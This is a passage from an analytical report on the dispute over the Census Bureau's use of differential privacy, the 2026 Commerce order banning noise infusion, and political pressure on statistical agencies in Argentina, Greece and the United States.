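Their argument about privacy is less convincing. Using last names alone, they predicted the wrong race for 40.9 percent of North Carolina voters. Adding census data protected with the final 2020 settings cut the error rate to 15.5 percent, and they concluded that the census still reveals much of what the Bureau wanted to protect. Like Francis's similar finding, this counts against the Bureau only if an accurate guess is a breach, and the Bureau could prevent such guesses only by making its tables useless. A stronger point is that six southern states already publish the self-reported race of about 40 million registered voters, which reduces the value of protecting that fact.

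The study's numbers are based on trial settings. Partly in response to an early version of the study, the Bureau raised the privacy-loss budget and revised the post-processing. The Bureau planned to release demonstration data with the final settings only several weeks after the states had received their 2020 figures, so outsiders could not test the final system before the states had to use its figures.

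Critics also thought the study made too much of small errors, given how many people any census misses or counts twice. Kenny and colleagues replied that this reasoning does not hold in law. In *Karcher v. Daggett* (1983), the Supreme Court acknowledged that the census is imperfect but refused to accept its imperfections as an excuse for unequal districts. The team knew of no redistricting case after 2020 in which anyone had adjusted for the noise. Both sides can be right, because an error of a few people hardly affects how well a count describes a town but can decide whether a court presumes a map to be lawful.

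### Alabama v. Commerce

On March 10, 2021, before the final data existed, Alabama, Congressman Robert Aderholt and two voters sued the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau. They asked the court to block differential privacy, which they said would produce deliberately skewed figures, and to force the Bureau to deliver its redistricting data, which the pandemic had delayed.

On June 29 a panel of three judges refused both requests without deciding whether the data would be accurate enough. The law Alabama relied on lets residents and members of Congress challenge a statistical method, but the judges held that it does not let a state do so. The congressman and the voters had that right, but the Bureau had not yet released the data, so nobody could say whether the noise would harm them. The plaintiffs' own expert had found that the trial versions tended to enlarge small populations,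 and the judges observed that this might preserve a person's voting power rather than dilute it.

The plaintiffs also claimed that the Bureau had broken the rules on how agencies make decisions. The judges accepted this alleged violation as a concrete injury. But the plaintiffs had waited 42 months after the first announcement and 27 months after the Bureau put the method in its formal plan, which made it hard to argue that they needed an emergency order.

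Newsom (2021), one of the judges, wrote separately in *Memorandum Opinion* that the plaintiffs had changed their case and "can't have it both ways." He recalled that they had first called the value of epsilon "immaterial," arguing that any use of differential privacy was unlawful. When the government replied that they should then have sued years earlier, they said the harm had become apparent only in November 2020, when the Bureau chose which figures to exempt from noise.

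The criticism was fair, but the timing was awkward for any challenger. The formal plan came out ten months before the first demonstration data, so anyone who sued promptly would have had little evidence of what the method did. Waiting for the final counts would have meant suing while states were already drawing districts from them, though the judges said that the individual plaintiffs might well return to court once the data were out.

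The judges let the procedural claims in Alabama's suit over differential privacy go ahead, the Daily Journal reported, so Sarathy and boyd were only partly right when they later wrote that the court dismissed the case for lack of standing. Alabama then asked to drop the suit, according to NBC Chicago. The court agreed on September 9, 2021, a few weeks after the states received their data, according to the American Redistricting Project's *Case Summary*. The same lawyers and experts brought another case, *Fair Lines America Foundation v. Commerce*. It was nominally about documents on how people in places such as prisons and dormitories were counted, but differential privacy became a central topic there too.

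### The noisy measurement files

Specialists in differential privacy trusted the noise but complained that they could not check the post-processing. The Bureau withheld the noisy measurements, which are the results before that step. For some research, these measurements are more useful than the published counts because the only error the system has added to them is noise with a known distribution. Analysts could also compare them with the published counts to see what bias post-processing had introduced.

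In 2021 more than 50 researchers, technologists and city officials asked the Bureau to publish the files along with the redistricting data, arguing that this would comply with the confidentiality law. The theory supports their argument, since the privacy guarantee comes from the noise alone.

Some lawyers and redistricting experts dreaded the idea of releasing a second set of counts, in which some places had negative populations, because redistricting depends on the assumption that there is one true set. The Bureau gave a similar reason when it turned down a freedom-of-information request for the files. The system had also taken extra, very detailed measurements for internal use. Nobody could reproduce the official figures without them, but releasing them might have revealed characteristics of the population that the Bureau had never meant to publish.

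In April 2023 the Bureau did release noisy measurements for the 2010 demonstration data. By that time most states had drawn their new districts.

The Bureau had withheld the files partly to preserve confidence in a single official count, but the delay deprived it of support it might have expected from the people best qualified to defend that count. Differential privacy experts would not vouch for a system they could not evaluate, and they were unsure how much protection such a large epsilon gave. Privacy advocates, who also cared about accurate data on minority communities, mostly kept quiet. Opponents appealed to the experts' own standards. A paid expert witness in the Alabama case told the Associated Press that the inventors of differential privacy considered so high an epsilon pointless.

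### Whether openness weakened trust

In *Differential Perspectives*, boyd and Sarathy argue that the conflict was fundamentally about what a census is. A statistic's authority, they say, rests on a shared picture of what it is, which they call a "statistical imaginary". For the census, that picture was a headcount exact down to the individual. The Constitution encourages this view by requiring an "actual Enumeration", and courts reinforce it when they compare districts person by person. The Bureau's statisticians had long thought of their figures as estimates with errors. When they began to say so in public, they contradicted the picture without offering another that people could accept. On this account, openness about error weakened trust, and further explanation deepened the disagreement.

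The Bureau also insisted that every published figure still look like a count of whole people, partly because its other computer systems needed data in that form and partly because negative populations would have upset users. Meeting this requirement took post-processing, which caused most of the quality problems that users found.

The evidence comes from boyd's four years of fieldwork, 47 interviews on this topic, more than a dozen public events, and documents such as court filings. The two researchers attributed a view to a group only if they had at least three examples and few or no counterexamples, and they showed drafts to 54 people involved in the dispute. This is good evidence of how the participants understood events, but weaker evidence of what caused the distrust, because nobody measured trust before and after the announcement and the interviewees already had a stake in the census.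 The Harvard team says none of its members were interviewed. Sarathy disclosed that she had contributed to a differential privacy project and received some funding through the Bureau.

Poor consultation could also explain much of the anger. The Bureau asked for comments only after it had chosen the method, in a notice that did not name it, and then gave users about three years to adapt, which many thought was too short. Better consultation might have kept the support of people who objected mainly to the process, but it would probably not have satisfied those who thought the older protection was good enough.

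Another explanation is that people lost trust because the figures were worse. The early demonstration data contained serious distortions, and every demonstration set had more noise than the final version. Users who judged the system by these data responded sensibly to what they saw. This explanation fits the technical complaints better than the idea that users had lost an illusion about the data. It doesn't explain the whole reaction, because few users had minded the distortions from swapping, although they had been unable to see them.

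Political motives played a part in the litigation, where the plaintiffs changed their theory to suit their procedural needs, but such motives explain less about the researchers. Kenny and colleagues say that they had no role in the Alabama case and wrote the first version of their paper to meet the Bureau's deadline for comments. Abdu and colleagues cite some allegations that differential privacy was a Trump administration scheme to manipulate federal funding, and others that it was a Democratic scheme to destabilise that administration. Sarathy and boyd (2026) wrote in *Statistical Imaginaries, State Legitimacy* that opinion did not divide along party lines, but events since October 2025 have made that remark out of date.

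That later paper compares four census methods, which is a harder test of the argument about openness. It draws on 83 interviews by boyd, 46 by Sarathy, and archives. Two of the methods, imputation and adjustment, were meant to improve accuracy. Imputation fills in missing people and answers, traditionally by copying them from a similar household nearby. Adjustment would have corrected the totals for groups that the census tends to miss. The other two methods are swapping and differential privacy.

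| Method | Visibility and complexity when introduced | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Imputation | Low | Quiet use from the 1940s; the Supreme Court upheld it in 2002 |
| Adjustment | High | Decades of lawsuits and partisan conflict; the Bureau gave it up |
| Swapping | Low | Main protection for the 2000 and 2010 censuses, with little objection |
| Differential privacy | High | Lawsuits and protests, but the Bureau used it in 2020 |

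The two prominent, complicated methods started long disputes, while the two obscure, easily explained ones met little resistance at first. The disputes then spread to the older methods. Utah challenged imputation in court only after the disputes over adjustment had drawn attention to it. Although Utah lost, the Bureau became so wary of further lawsuits that it kept using a technique from 1960 even though better ones were available.

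Four cases are too few to separate the effect of visibility from the effects of other differences between the methods, and Sarathy and boyd do not claim that visibility and complexity predict controversy. Differential privacy, unlike swapping, changed the total population of blocks, so users had a substantive reason to treat the two differently. Imputation is better evidence for their view. It adds people to the official totals, which can affect political representation, yet it attracted little attention for half a century. This suggests that obscurity can protect a method from challenge. Obscurity does not make the resulting trust well founded, however, and Sarathy and boyd warn that hidden methods lead to larger conflicts later.

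### Published code without a say in the decision

Abdu and colleagues ask why the Bureau did not gain the trust it had hoped for, even though it did nearly everything that advocates of accountable algorithms recommend. It published its source code, released trial data, ran tutorials and asked repeatedly for comments. They studied public documents using a "handoff" analysis, which examines what else changes when an organisation replaces one part of a system with another.

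They found that the new method shifted power to computer scientists from demographers and advocates who had understood the older methods but could no longer follow the details. The code and trial data were of limited use to a community unless it had its own trusted person to interpret them.

The new method also focused public debate on the value of epsilon, because epsilon expresses the balance between privacy and accuracy as a single number. Outsiders influenced that value but had much less say over earlier and more important choices, such as how to interpret the confidentiality law, whether to use differential privacy, and whether to keep block populations exact.

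On this account, people learned that the figures contained deliberate errors, but they could not compare those errors with the ones from swapping, inspect the results before post-processing, or reopen the choice of method. Their distrust is therefore evidence about this kind of partial disclosure. We can infer little from it about how they would have reacted if the Bureau had let them check the figures fully and take part in the main decisions.

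## The 2026 order that banned statistical noise

Until late 2025, the debate over differential privacy was mostly among researchers, statisticians and redistricting experts, although Alabama's Republican officials had sued over it. It became a national partisan issue on October 6, 2025, when Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the method had helped Democrats gain House seats. Eight months later, the Commerce Department banned differential privacy and every other kind of noise infusion at the Census Bureau.

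### The claim about House seats

Senator Jim Banks wrote in *Senator Banks Calls for Investigation into 2020 Census Miscounts and Data Integrity* (2025) that differential privacy "scrambles the populations of states and voting districts". He said that the census had miscounted 14 states, partly because of this method, and that Democrats had gained at least six House seats. He asked Lutnick to republish the 2020 results from the unaltered records, abandon the method for 2030 and ask people about their citizenship. Banks's post on X summarising the accusation drew more than 8.5 million views, according to Talking Points Memo's *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes* (2026).

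The noise cannot have shifted a House seat from one state to another, because the Bureau added none to the state population totals that determine how many seats each state gets. A Bureau memorandum cited in Banks's own letter confirms this, as Jarosz, Dick and Caal (2025) point out in *Census 2020*. Republishing the census from the unaltered records would give every state the population it already has. Banks also blamed the Biden administration, but the Bureau adopted the method during Donald Trump's first term, then chose the final settings and released the redistricting data under Joe Biden.

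The miscounts were real. After the census, the Bureau ran the Post-Enumeration Survey, which interviewed a separate sample of households to estimate how many people the census had missed or counted twice. It found significant undercounts in six states and overcounts in eight. The largest undercount was in Arkansas, where the census missed 5.04 percent of the population, or around 160,000 people. The largest overcount was in Hawaii, at 6.79 percent. Noise would have changed each state total by about two people on average if the Bureau had treated state totals as it treated county totals. To explain the miscounts, Jarosz and colleagues point instead to the pandemic, the Trump administration's early end to the count, and funding shortfalls that eliminated field tests.

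Senator Jim Banks had some reason to suspect a partisan effect. On the list of states he posted on his website (Banks 2025), five of the six undercounted states are mostly Republican and six of the eight overcounted states are Democratic. In March 2026, the Republican-led House Oversight Committee (2026) said that census errors had wrongly given Colorado a House seat, let Rhode Island and Minnesota keep seats they should have lost, and denied seats to Texas and Florida. The committee blamed differential privacy and mistakes in counting people in places such as prisons and dormitories. Yet its press release, *Comer Continues Oversight of U.S. Census Bureau After Significant Errors* (2026), credited the Post-Enumeration Survey with revealing the errors.

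Miscounts this large could well have shifted seats between states, but removing the noise would not correct them. That would require adjusting the state totals based on the survey, an idea the Bureau had abandoned long before.

Banks had a stronger complaint about redistricting. The noise did change the populations of blocks, and he warned that districts drawn from those figures might be unlawful. The Washington Examiner's *Census wars* also bases the critics' case on redistricting and accepts that the noise did not affect state totals. The partisan part of the argument is still weak. Jarosz and colleagues note that the method slightly inflated small populations, so rural areas would, if anything, lose some representation without it.

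Steven Ruggles, the population researcher who had attacked the Bureau's reconstruction experiment, also rejected the political claim. He directs IPUMS, the data project that warned against the Bureau's plans in 2018, so he had no reason to protect the method's reputation. He told Talking Points Memo that neither differential privacy nor swapping could affect the division of House seats, and that ending differential privacy would have "no impact on anything political". He is right about House seats, but the second statement may go slightly too far. Kenny and colleagues found that noise could affect which districts had a majority-minority population, though they were testing noisier trial data.

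### What the order bans and permits

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), also known as Department Administrative Order 216-26, took effect on June 4, 2026. It covers statistical products released by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national economic accounts. The order defines noise infusion as modifying a dataset by adding random values to some entries, and forbids it for any of these products. It leaves the agencies two methods:

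- **Coarsening** reduces detail through rounding, grouping or ranges. The agencies must prefer it for all products.
- **Suppression**, or leaving values out, is a last resort for when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability.

The order briefly gives two reasons: the department's "primary objective" is to provide accurate and objective information, and confidentiality laws differ between products, so the agencies must evaluate the law for each one. It cites no case in which noise had damaged a statistic and does not estimate the ban's cost. A department spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, said that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the figures. She did not respond when NPR asked for examples, according to Connecticut Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

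An administrative order cannot override a statute, and by its own terms this one should not be read as conflicting with the law. The Bureau must therefore still protect every respondent as Title 13 requires, but it has fewer methods for doing so.

The order mentions neither differential privacy nor swapping. The Bureau addressed swapping in guidance dated July 31. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart 2026) describes that guidance and a public session the Bureau's leaders held two days later. The Bureau counts swapping as noise infusion because it changes the values in people's records, so users who had wanted a return to the 2010 method, which relied on swapping, lost that option too. The Bureau also prohibits synthetic data, meaning artificial records, as the final protection for a published product.

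The Bureau still allows probabilistic rounding, with approval for each product, except in the 2030 census. This method might round a count of 7 to 5 with a probability of 60 percent and to 10 with a probability of 40 percent, which averages out at 7. It changes published numbers at random, much as noise does, but the Bureau classes it as coarsening.

The department drew up the policy with technical guidance from the Bureau but without public consultation. The Census Project's *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (2026) acknowledges that such orders are internal directives that do not require a comment period, but many data users thought the process inadequate for so large a change. The policy also conflicted with earlier work by the Bureau's own experts. The Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* reports that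 a working group compared ten methods and agreed that noise with a formal privacy guarantee would best protect total population counts.

### The supporters' case

Some supporters object to noise on principle. Mayfield (2025) told a House hearing that differential privacy violates the constitutional requirement of an "actual enumeration". But that clause covers how House seats are divided among the states, and the figures used for that contained no noise. In August 2026, Republican state lawmakers asked Trump to appoint a new census director, and Beryl Amedée, who chairs the Louisiana Freedom Caucus, cited "admitted inaccuracies and distortions" from methods such as differential privacy, according to The Federalist's *142 State Lawmakers Urge Trump to Appoint Census Director* (2026).

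The Center for Renewing America, a group founded by Trump's budget director, Russell Vought, has a more specific aim. In its explainer on the 2020 census, it argues that even with a citizenship question, differential privacy would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals". Cynthia Dwork, a Harvard computer scientist and a pioneer of differential privacy, quotes this passage in *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026) and replies that the law requires the Bureau to conceal this kind of fact. Other leading researchers in the field co-signed her essay.

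The reply is sound. According to Hart, the Bureau's leaders say their reading of the confidentiality law has not changed and they still consider re-identifying respondents unacceptable. The ban therefore gives nobody a lawful way to learn an individual's citizenship. It could even make detailed citizenship data harder to publish, because a count of noncitizens by block would contain many small numbers that the Bureau would have to group or withhold.

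The Bureau's leaders have offered a better defence. Michael Hawes, who chaired the August session, said the balance between accuracy, detail and confidentiality is "inherently a policy decision". Hart agrees, and thinks Bureau staff long presented the choice of epsilon as a technical matter when it was a judgment about acceptable risk. On this view, an administration may legitimately decide to give accuracy more weight.

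Another argument for the order is that users can see what coarsening does. A reader told that a town has "40 to 49" residents of a certain age knows how much detail is missing, whereas a noisy 43 looks exact, which was a problem throughout the 2020 dispute.

Neither argument requires a ban. The department could have ordered a larger privacy-loss budget to make the figures more accurate, or published error ranges to make the error visible. Coarsening is also not necessarily more accurate than adding noise. Rounding counts to the nearest ten changes them by 2.5 people on average. Laplace noise has the same average error at ε = 0.4 and a smaller one at any larger ε. It does occasionally produce a large error, while rounding is never off by more than five.

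Nathan Goldschlag, who spent nearly 17 years at the Census Bureau, sympathises with the order's aim but not with the order itself. In the Economic Innovation Group's *A new threat to economic data*, he argues that statistical agencies often withhold too much. In 2022, for example, the Bureau proposed rounding wages and hiding more locations in the public files of its main employment survey, then backed down when users objected. But unless the confidentiality laws change, he expects agencies to publish less once they lose one of their tools.

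### How grouped totals can reveal one firm

Dwork and her co-signers argue that the order returns the agencies to techniques from the early 1970s and will lead to less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. They support the point about protection by extending Goldschlag's brewery example. If a county has only one brewery, the county's brewery employment total reveals that firm's headcount. If it has two, each owner can subtract their own headcount from the total to learn the other's.

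The extended example has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The Bureau cannot publish a figure for a single firm, so it groups the firms by town and by trade. Suppose the firms employ the following numbers of people.

| | North Bend | South Bend | Both towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brewery | 42 | 27 | 69 |
| Bottling company | 16 | 11 | 27 |
| Both firms | 58 | 38 | 96 |

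The Bureau publishes only the totals in the last row and the last column. A reader who assumes that every firm has at least one employee can work out only that the North Bend brewery has between 32 and 57 employees.

Now suppose that the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company are publicly owned, and that the Bureau also publishes total employment at publicly owned firms, which is 42 + 11 = 53. Adding this to the brewery total of 69 counts the North Bend brewery twice and both South Bend firms once. Subtracting the South Bend total of 38 leaves twice the North Bend brewery's headcount:

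(69 + 53 − 38) / 2 = 42

The other three headcounts follow by subtraction. Every published total covers at least two firms, yet together the totals reveal each firm's headcount. The Bureau's reconstruction of the 2010 census worked the same way, with far more published figures than these six.

The example shows that grouping alone can fail, but the order also allows rounding. If the Bureau rounded all these totals to the nearest ten, the North Bend brewery could have anywhere from 33 to 46 employees. The Bureau could widen that range by rounding more heavily, or leave out the total for publicly owned firms, but readers would lose information either way.

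Adding noise is another way to protect confidential data while publishing detailed statistics. For County Business Patterns, its series on local employment by industry, the Bureau has long multiplied each firm's headcount by a random number that raises or lowers it slightly. These changes largely cancel out in totals that cover many firms. Dwork and her co-signers are therefore right that banning noise forces a harder choice between detail and protection. Whether their stronger claim holds, that the order is incompatible with the Bureau's two duties, depends on how much detail the public needs.

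### What the Bureau can still publish

The Bureau must stop using noise, swapping or synthetic records as the final protection for new products, but not all at once. The American Community Survey and some employment data have longer to comply, and the Bureau may still make new products from internal files that already contain noise, as long as it adds no more. At the August session, its leaders said that they were not discontinuing any product because of the order, and figures already published will stay as they are. But Hawes also said, "There will be consequences." The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) warns that the permitted methods can reduce the amount and detail of data, especially for small areas and small population groups. It sets out these plans:

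| Product | Plan |
|---|---|
| 2030 census | New methods, with trial data in mid-2027 |
| American Community Survey | Gradual change, complete by 2029 |
| County Business Patterns | Search for an alternative to noise |
| Quarterly Financial Report | Return to suppression |
| Employment data built on state records | Noise continues where state agreements require it, until the agreements change |
| Most economic indicators | No change, because they already use suppression |

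Outsiders expect heavier losses. John Abowd, who led the adoption of differential privacy, told NPR that redistricting data would become drastically less detailed and probably unusable for most political mapmakers. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) gives the example of Kansas, where 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 residents and even county figures may be hard to publish. The last redistricting data without noise, from 1980, had much less detail on race and geography and did not count people of voting age separately, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026).

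These remain predictions, and the one major test so far has had a mixed result. On August 4, the Census Bureau (2026) said it could not yet set a release date for the one-year estimates from the American Community Survey, its largest survey, because it was still working out how to comply with the order. The Census Project's *Over 100 Incredibly Diverse Organizations Write to Lutnick Critical of Delay* (2026) reports that a month later, more than 100 businesses, nonprofits and academic bodies asked Lutnick to postpone the order.

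The estimates came out on October 29. They cover places with at least 65,000 people, and a supplementary set covers places with at least 20,000. Smaller places depend on the survey's five-year estimates. On December 4, the Census Bureau (2026) said it hoped to release those in January 2027.

### The 2030 census as of December 2026

The dispute over noise has become part of a larger one about whom the census should count. In September 2026, the administration proposed a rule, the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026). Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) explains that the rule would exclude people who are neither citizens nor green-card holders from a key set of 2030 results. The Fourteenth Amendment requires those results to include the "whole number of persons in each state", and no previous census has excluded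 residents because of their immigration status.

The rule would also end the census question on race and ethnicity, which every census since 1790 has asked in some form. The Association of Public Data Users, citing news reports on a draft, says officials used the noise ban as a reason to drop some demographic questions. The department justified the ban as a way to give the public accurate information, but if the association is right, officials also used it to justify collecting less information.

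Several lawsuits overlap with these plans. America First Legal, a group co-founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, sued in 2025 to force the release of new 2020 results without differential privacy. A three-judge court ruled that it had sued too late. The group had refiled the case by June 2026, and the case still challenged another of the Bureau's statistical techniques. Missouri and other Republican-led states have asked courts to exclude residents without legal status and people on temporary visas from census numbers. Republicans in Congress have backed bills to exclude some or all noncitizens.

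Most decisions about the 2030 census are still open. The administration must send Congress its proposed question topics by April 1, 2027, and Congress has final authority over the census. According to Hart, the Bureau will consider public feedback on the trial data due later that year when it chooses its protection methods in 2028. The next president takes office in January 2029 and will have time to revoke the order and reverse other changes before the count begins.

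## Political pressure on statisticians in Argentina, Greece and the United States

The Commerce Department told the Census Bureau which methods it could use, but not what figures to report. Argentina's government went further and, from 2007, had its statistics office publish false inflation figures. Greece spent years prosecuting its chief statistician over a deficit figure that the European Union's statisticians had approved. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics on the day the bureau reported weak job growth. Governments can punish people for accurate figures as well as reward them for false ones, so a figure's quality and the treatment of the people who produced it should be judged separately.

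### Argentina's inflation index

Argentina's statistics office, INDEC, had a good reputation until early 2007, when the government replaced Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index. Her successor, Beatriz Paglieri, was close to Guillermo Moreno, the official in charge of controlling prices. A news report from the time, *Doubts on price data grow in Argentina*, describes economists' fears that the government would manipulate the index. Bevacqua later said she lost her job because she had refused orders to manipulate it, according to GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA*. MercoPress (2012) carried an account in which Moreno warned INDEC's staff that their figures had better not show inflation shooting up.

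Former staff said the new managers lowered the index in several ways, such as leaving out increases in the cost of health insurance and holidays, and using prices that supermarkets had agreed with the government instead of those that shoppers paid.

INDEC reported that prices rose 8.5 percent in 2007, down from 9.8 percent in 2006. Private estimates ranged from 17 to 22 percent, according to MercoPress' *The inflation data no one understands* (2008). LatinFinance's *Argentina's INDEC Under Fire Again* reports that Goldman Sachs estimated 16 to 20 percent from tax receipts and supermarket sales. INDEC employees who had lost their posts estimated 22 to 26 percent.

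These estimates came from people with incomplete data, some of whom had a grievance. The economist Alberto Cavallo ran a better test in *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), using prices collected from the websites of large supermarkets in five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. Inflation calculated from these prices was close to the official rate in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but nearly three times the official rate in Argentina. Supermarket prices leave out rents and most services, but if that had been the main reason for the gap, similar gaps should have appeared in the other four countries.

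MercoPress (2008) reports that the low inflation figure helped the government by holding down wage demands and reducing payments on government bonds linked to the index. If prices really rose 20 percent in 2007, a bond worth 100 pesos in January had to be worth 120 by December to keep its purchasing power. The official index raised it to only 108.5, so the holder lost nearly 10 percent of the bond's real value. The index also hid poverty, because the poverty line depends on food prices, which the displaced employees thought had risen by as much as 35 percent.

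In 2011, the government fined several private forecasters, including Bevacqua, who by then published her own index, under a law against inaccurate commercial advertising. The usual fine was 500,000 pesos, then worth more than $100,000. Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, responded by publishing an average of the private estimates under their own names. The government could not fine the company that produced Cavallo's online index because it was based in the United States.

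The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in February 2013 for supplying inaccurate data on inflation and economic growth, the first time it had censured a member for this reason. The government froze supermarket prices the same month. In *Argentina's inflation deception*, Cavallo pointed out that the prices of goods under earlier controls had risen about as fast as other prices. He also predicted that INDEC, the national statistics agency, would take a long time to regain public trust.

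INDEC introduced a new index in 2014, but its figures remained well below private estimates. Serious reform began after the government changed in December 2015. The new administration declared a national statistical emergency and put INDEC under Jorge Todesca, an economist whose firm had been among those fined. INDEC stopped publishing the index for several months while rebuilding it, and referred people to figures from the city of Buenos Aires and the province of San Luis. Bevacqua returned, but soon left after disagreeing with Todesca over how long the work would take. Publication resumed in June 2016, and the IMF lifted its censure that November, nearly ten years after Bevacqua's removal.

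### Greece's deficit and its chief statistician

In Greece, the head of the statistics office was punished even though its figures had become more reliable. Xafa (2025) recalls in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* that the country had understated its deficits so often that "Greek statistics" had become synonymous with fraud. Andreas Georgiou, who had worked at the IMF for two decades, took over the newly independent statistics authority, ELSTAT, in August 2010. That November he sent Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, a revised 2009 deficit of 15.4 percent of national income, up from the published 13.6 percent. Part of the increase came from counting some loss-making public companies as part of the government, as EU accounting rules required.

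The evidence for the revised figure is strong. Eurostat accepted the figure without reservations. In October 2026, the Euro2day article *Eurostat* reported that the agency had expressed no reservations about Greek budget data since November 2010. Greece still uses the same method.

Former members of ELSTAT's board nevertheless accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit, and politicians blamed him for the spending cuts that Greece's creditors demanded. But Greece had already agreed to severe cuts as part of its first bailout in May 2010, three months before he took the job. A larger deficit figure may have added to the pressure for later cuts, but that would not make the figure wrong. Xafa, a former member of the IMF's Executive Board and a firm defender of Georgiou, argues that the accusations suited both main governing parties because they shifted blame for the country's insolvency onto someone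 else.

Three sets of proceedings followed.

| Accusation | Course of the case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Inflating the 2009 deficit | The Supreme Court overturned two decisions to clear him | Judges cleared him a third time in 2019 |
| Breach of duty, for sending the figures to Eurostat without a board vote | Acquittal in 2016, conviction and suspended two-year sentence in 2017, upheld in 2018 | The Supreme Court annulled the conviction in August 2026 |
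| Slander, for defending the figures in public | Conviction in 2017, upheld in 2021 | The Supreme Court annulled the 2021 decision in 2023 |

The central question in the breach-of-duty case against Andreas Georgiou was whether a board may vote on a statistic. The European Statistics Code of Practice gives heads of statistical offices "the sole responsibility for deciding on statistical methods, standards and procedures", as quoted by IOL. The Greek courts still convicted him, and refused his request to ask the EU's Court of Justice what the rule meant. In March 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied him a fair trial. Greece challenged the ruling in June and withdrew the challenge in July, according to Amstat News (2023). The Greek Supreme Court then agreed to reopen the case. In September 2025, one of its deputy prosecutors said that the convicting court had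 misread the code, and the conviction was annulled 11 months later.

Georgiou could lose the slander case even if he was right about the deficit, because the Greek offence of "simple slander" covers true statements that damage someone's reputation. The American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece's Georgiou* (2021) explains that prosecutors also investigated his efforts to keep ELSTAT's data confidential, although the European code requires confidentiality.

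### The US jobs report of August 2025

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that US employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimate for May from 144,000 to 19,000 and its estimate for June from 147,000 to 14,000, a combined reduction of 258,000. Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He called the numbers "rigged", according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*, but gave no evidence. The Senate had confirmed her 86 to 8 in January 2024 (Fortune, 2025).

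The Bureau revises these figures every month as a matter of routine. It surveys about 121,000 businesses and government agencies, many of which reply late. In simplified form, it estimates total employment by comparing the same employers in two successive months:

jobs this month = jobs last month × (respondents' jobs this month / the same respondents' jobs last month)

It then adjusts for businesses that have opened or closed and for seasonal changes. As late replies arrive over the next two months, it recalculates the estimate and publishes the result.

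A small percentage change in estimated total employment can have a large effect on reported monthly job growth. The United States had almost 160 million payroll jobs, so a shift of a tenth of a percent amounts to about 160,000 jobs, more than the growth the Bureau had first reported for either month. The two revisions lowered the estimated number of jobs in June by only 0.16 percent, but they removed nearly all the growth reported for those months. The Bureau called the revisions larger than normal.

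Once a year, the Bureau also checks its survey against tax records for unemployment insurance, which cover nearly every employer. In September 2025, after McEntarfer had left, a preliminary check suggested the survey had overstated March employment by 911,000. Large downward corrections therefore continued without her, although this check does not directly test the May and June figures.

Trump also accused McEntarfer of inflating job numbers before the 2024 election to help the Democrats. The Bureau had overstated employment in that period, but it announced a preliminary correction of 818,000 jobs in August 2024, more than two months before the vote, when the news could only embarrass the Democrats. Career economists calculate the estimates without the commissioner's input, according to Fox Business' *Trump picks veteran staffer to head Bureau of Labor Statistics*. Users had good reason to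 complain that the first estimates were imprecise, but the imprecision was not evidence of rigging.

The Bureau went a year without a confirmed head. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a frequent critic of the Bureau. Economists across the political spectrum objected, and the White House withdrew the nomination. Trump then chose Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who had joined the Bureau in 2015. At his confirmation hearing in June 2026, Matsumoto promised to protect the Bureau's independence. The Senate confirmed him on August 7 by 51 votes to 47 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). The vote also covered dozens of other nominees, so the margin is weak evidence of senators' opinion of him.

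Matsumoto inherited a weakened agency. *Instilling Trust through Statistics* (Kroese, 2025), an article by the IMF's chief statistician, cites an estimate that the agency's budget has fallen 22 percent since 2010 after inflation. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* quotes Heidi Shierholz, a former chief economist at the Labor Department, who said that cuts had "knee-capped" the Bureau. She expects whistleblowers would expose any real meddling with the figures, but thinks Trump's accusations and the lack of money may do more lasting damage to public trust.

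The dismissal's own effect on public trust is hard to isolate. *The Effectiveness of the US Approach to Statistical Agency Professional Autonomy* (Potok, 2026) describes a national survey that has asked Americans about federal statistics every month since June 2025. Only two months of answers predate the dismissal, and the questions concern federal statistics in general. In July 2024, the same monitoring project had also found that most of the agencies already had significant weaknesses in their independence, their support from parent departments, or their budgets and staffing.

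### Which safeguards held

The broadest safeguard is the United Nations' Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which the General Assembly endorsed in 2014. Under these principles, statisticians choose their methods on professional grounds, explain them publicly and may comment on the misuse of their figures. No court enforces the principles, and breaking them carries no penalty. Statisticians' associations, including the ISI (2025), cited them in Georgiou's defence, which helped to keep his case in public view. Greek courts still convicted him of slander for speaking up about his own figures, even though the principles expressly allow this.

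Release dates announced in advance are meant to stop governments from holding back bad news. They worked in the United States, where the July jobs report came out on schedule with its revisions intact. Argentina's INDEC also kept up its monthly releases, and even published its December 2007 figures during a bomb threat, but a release schedule gives no protection when the figures are false.

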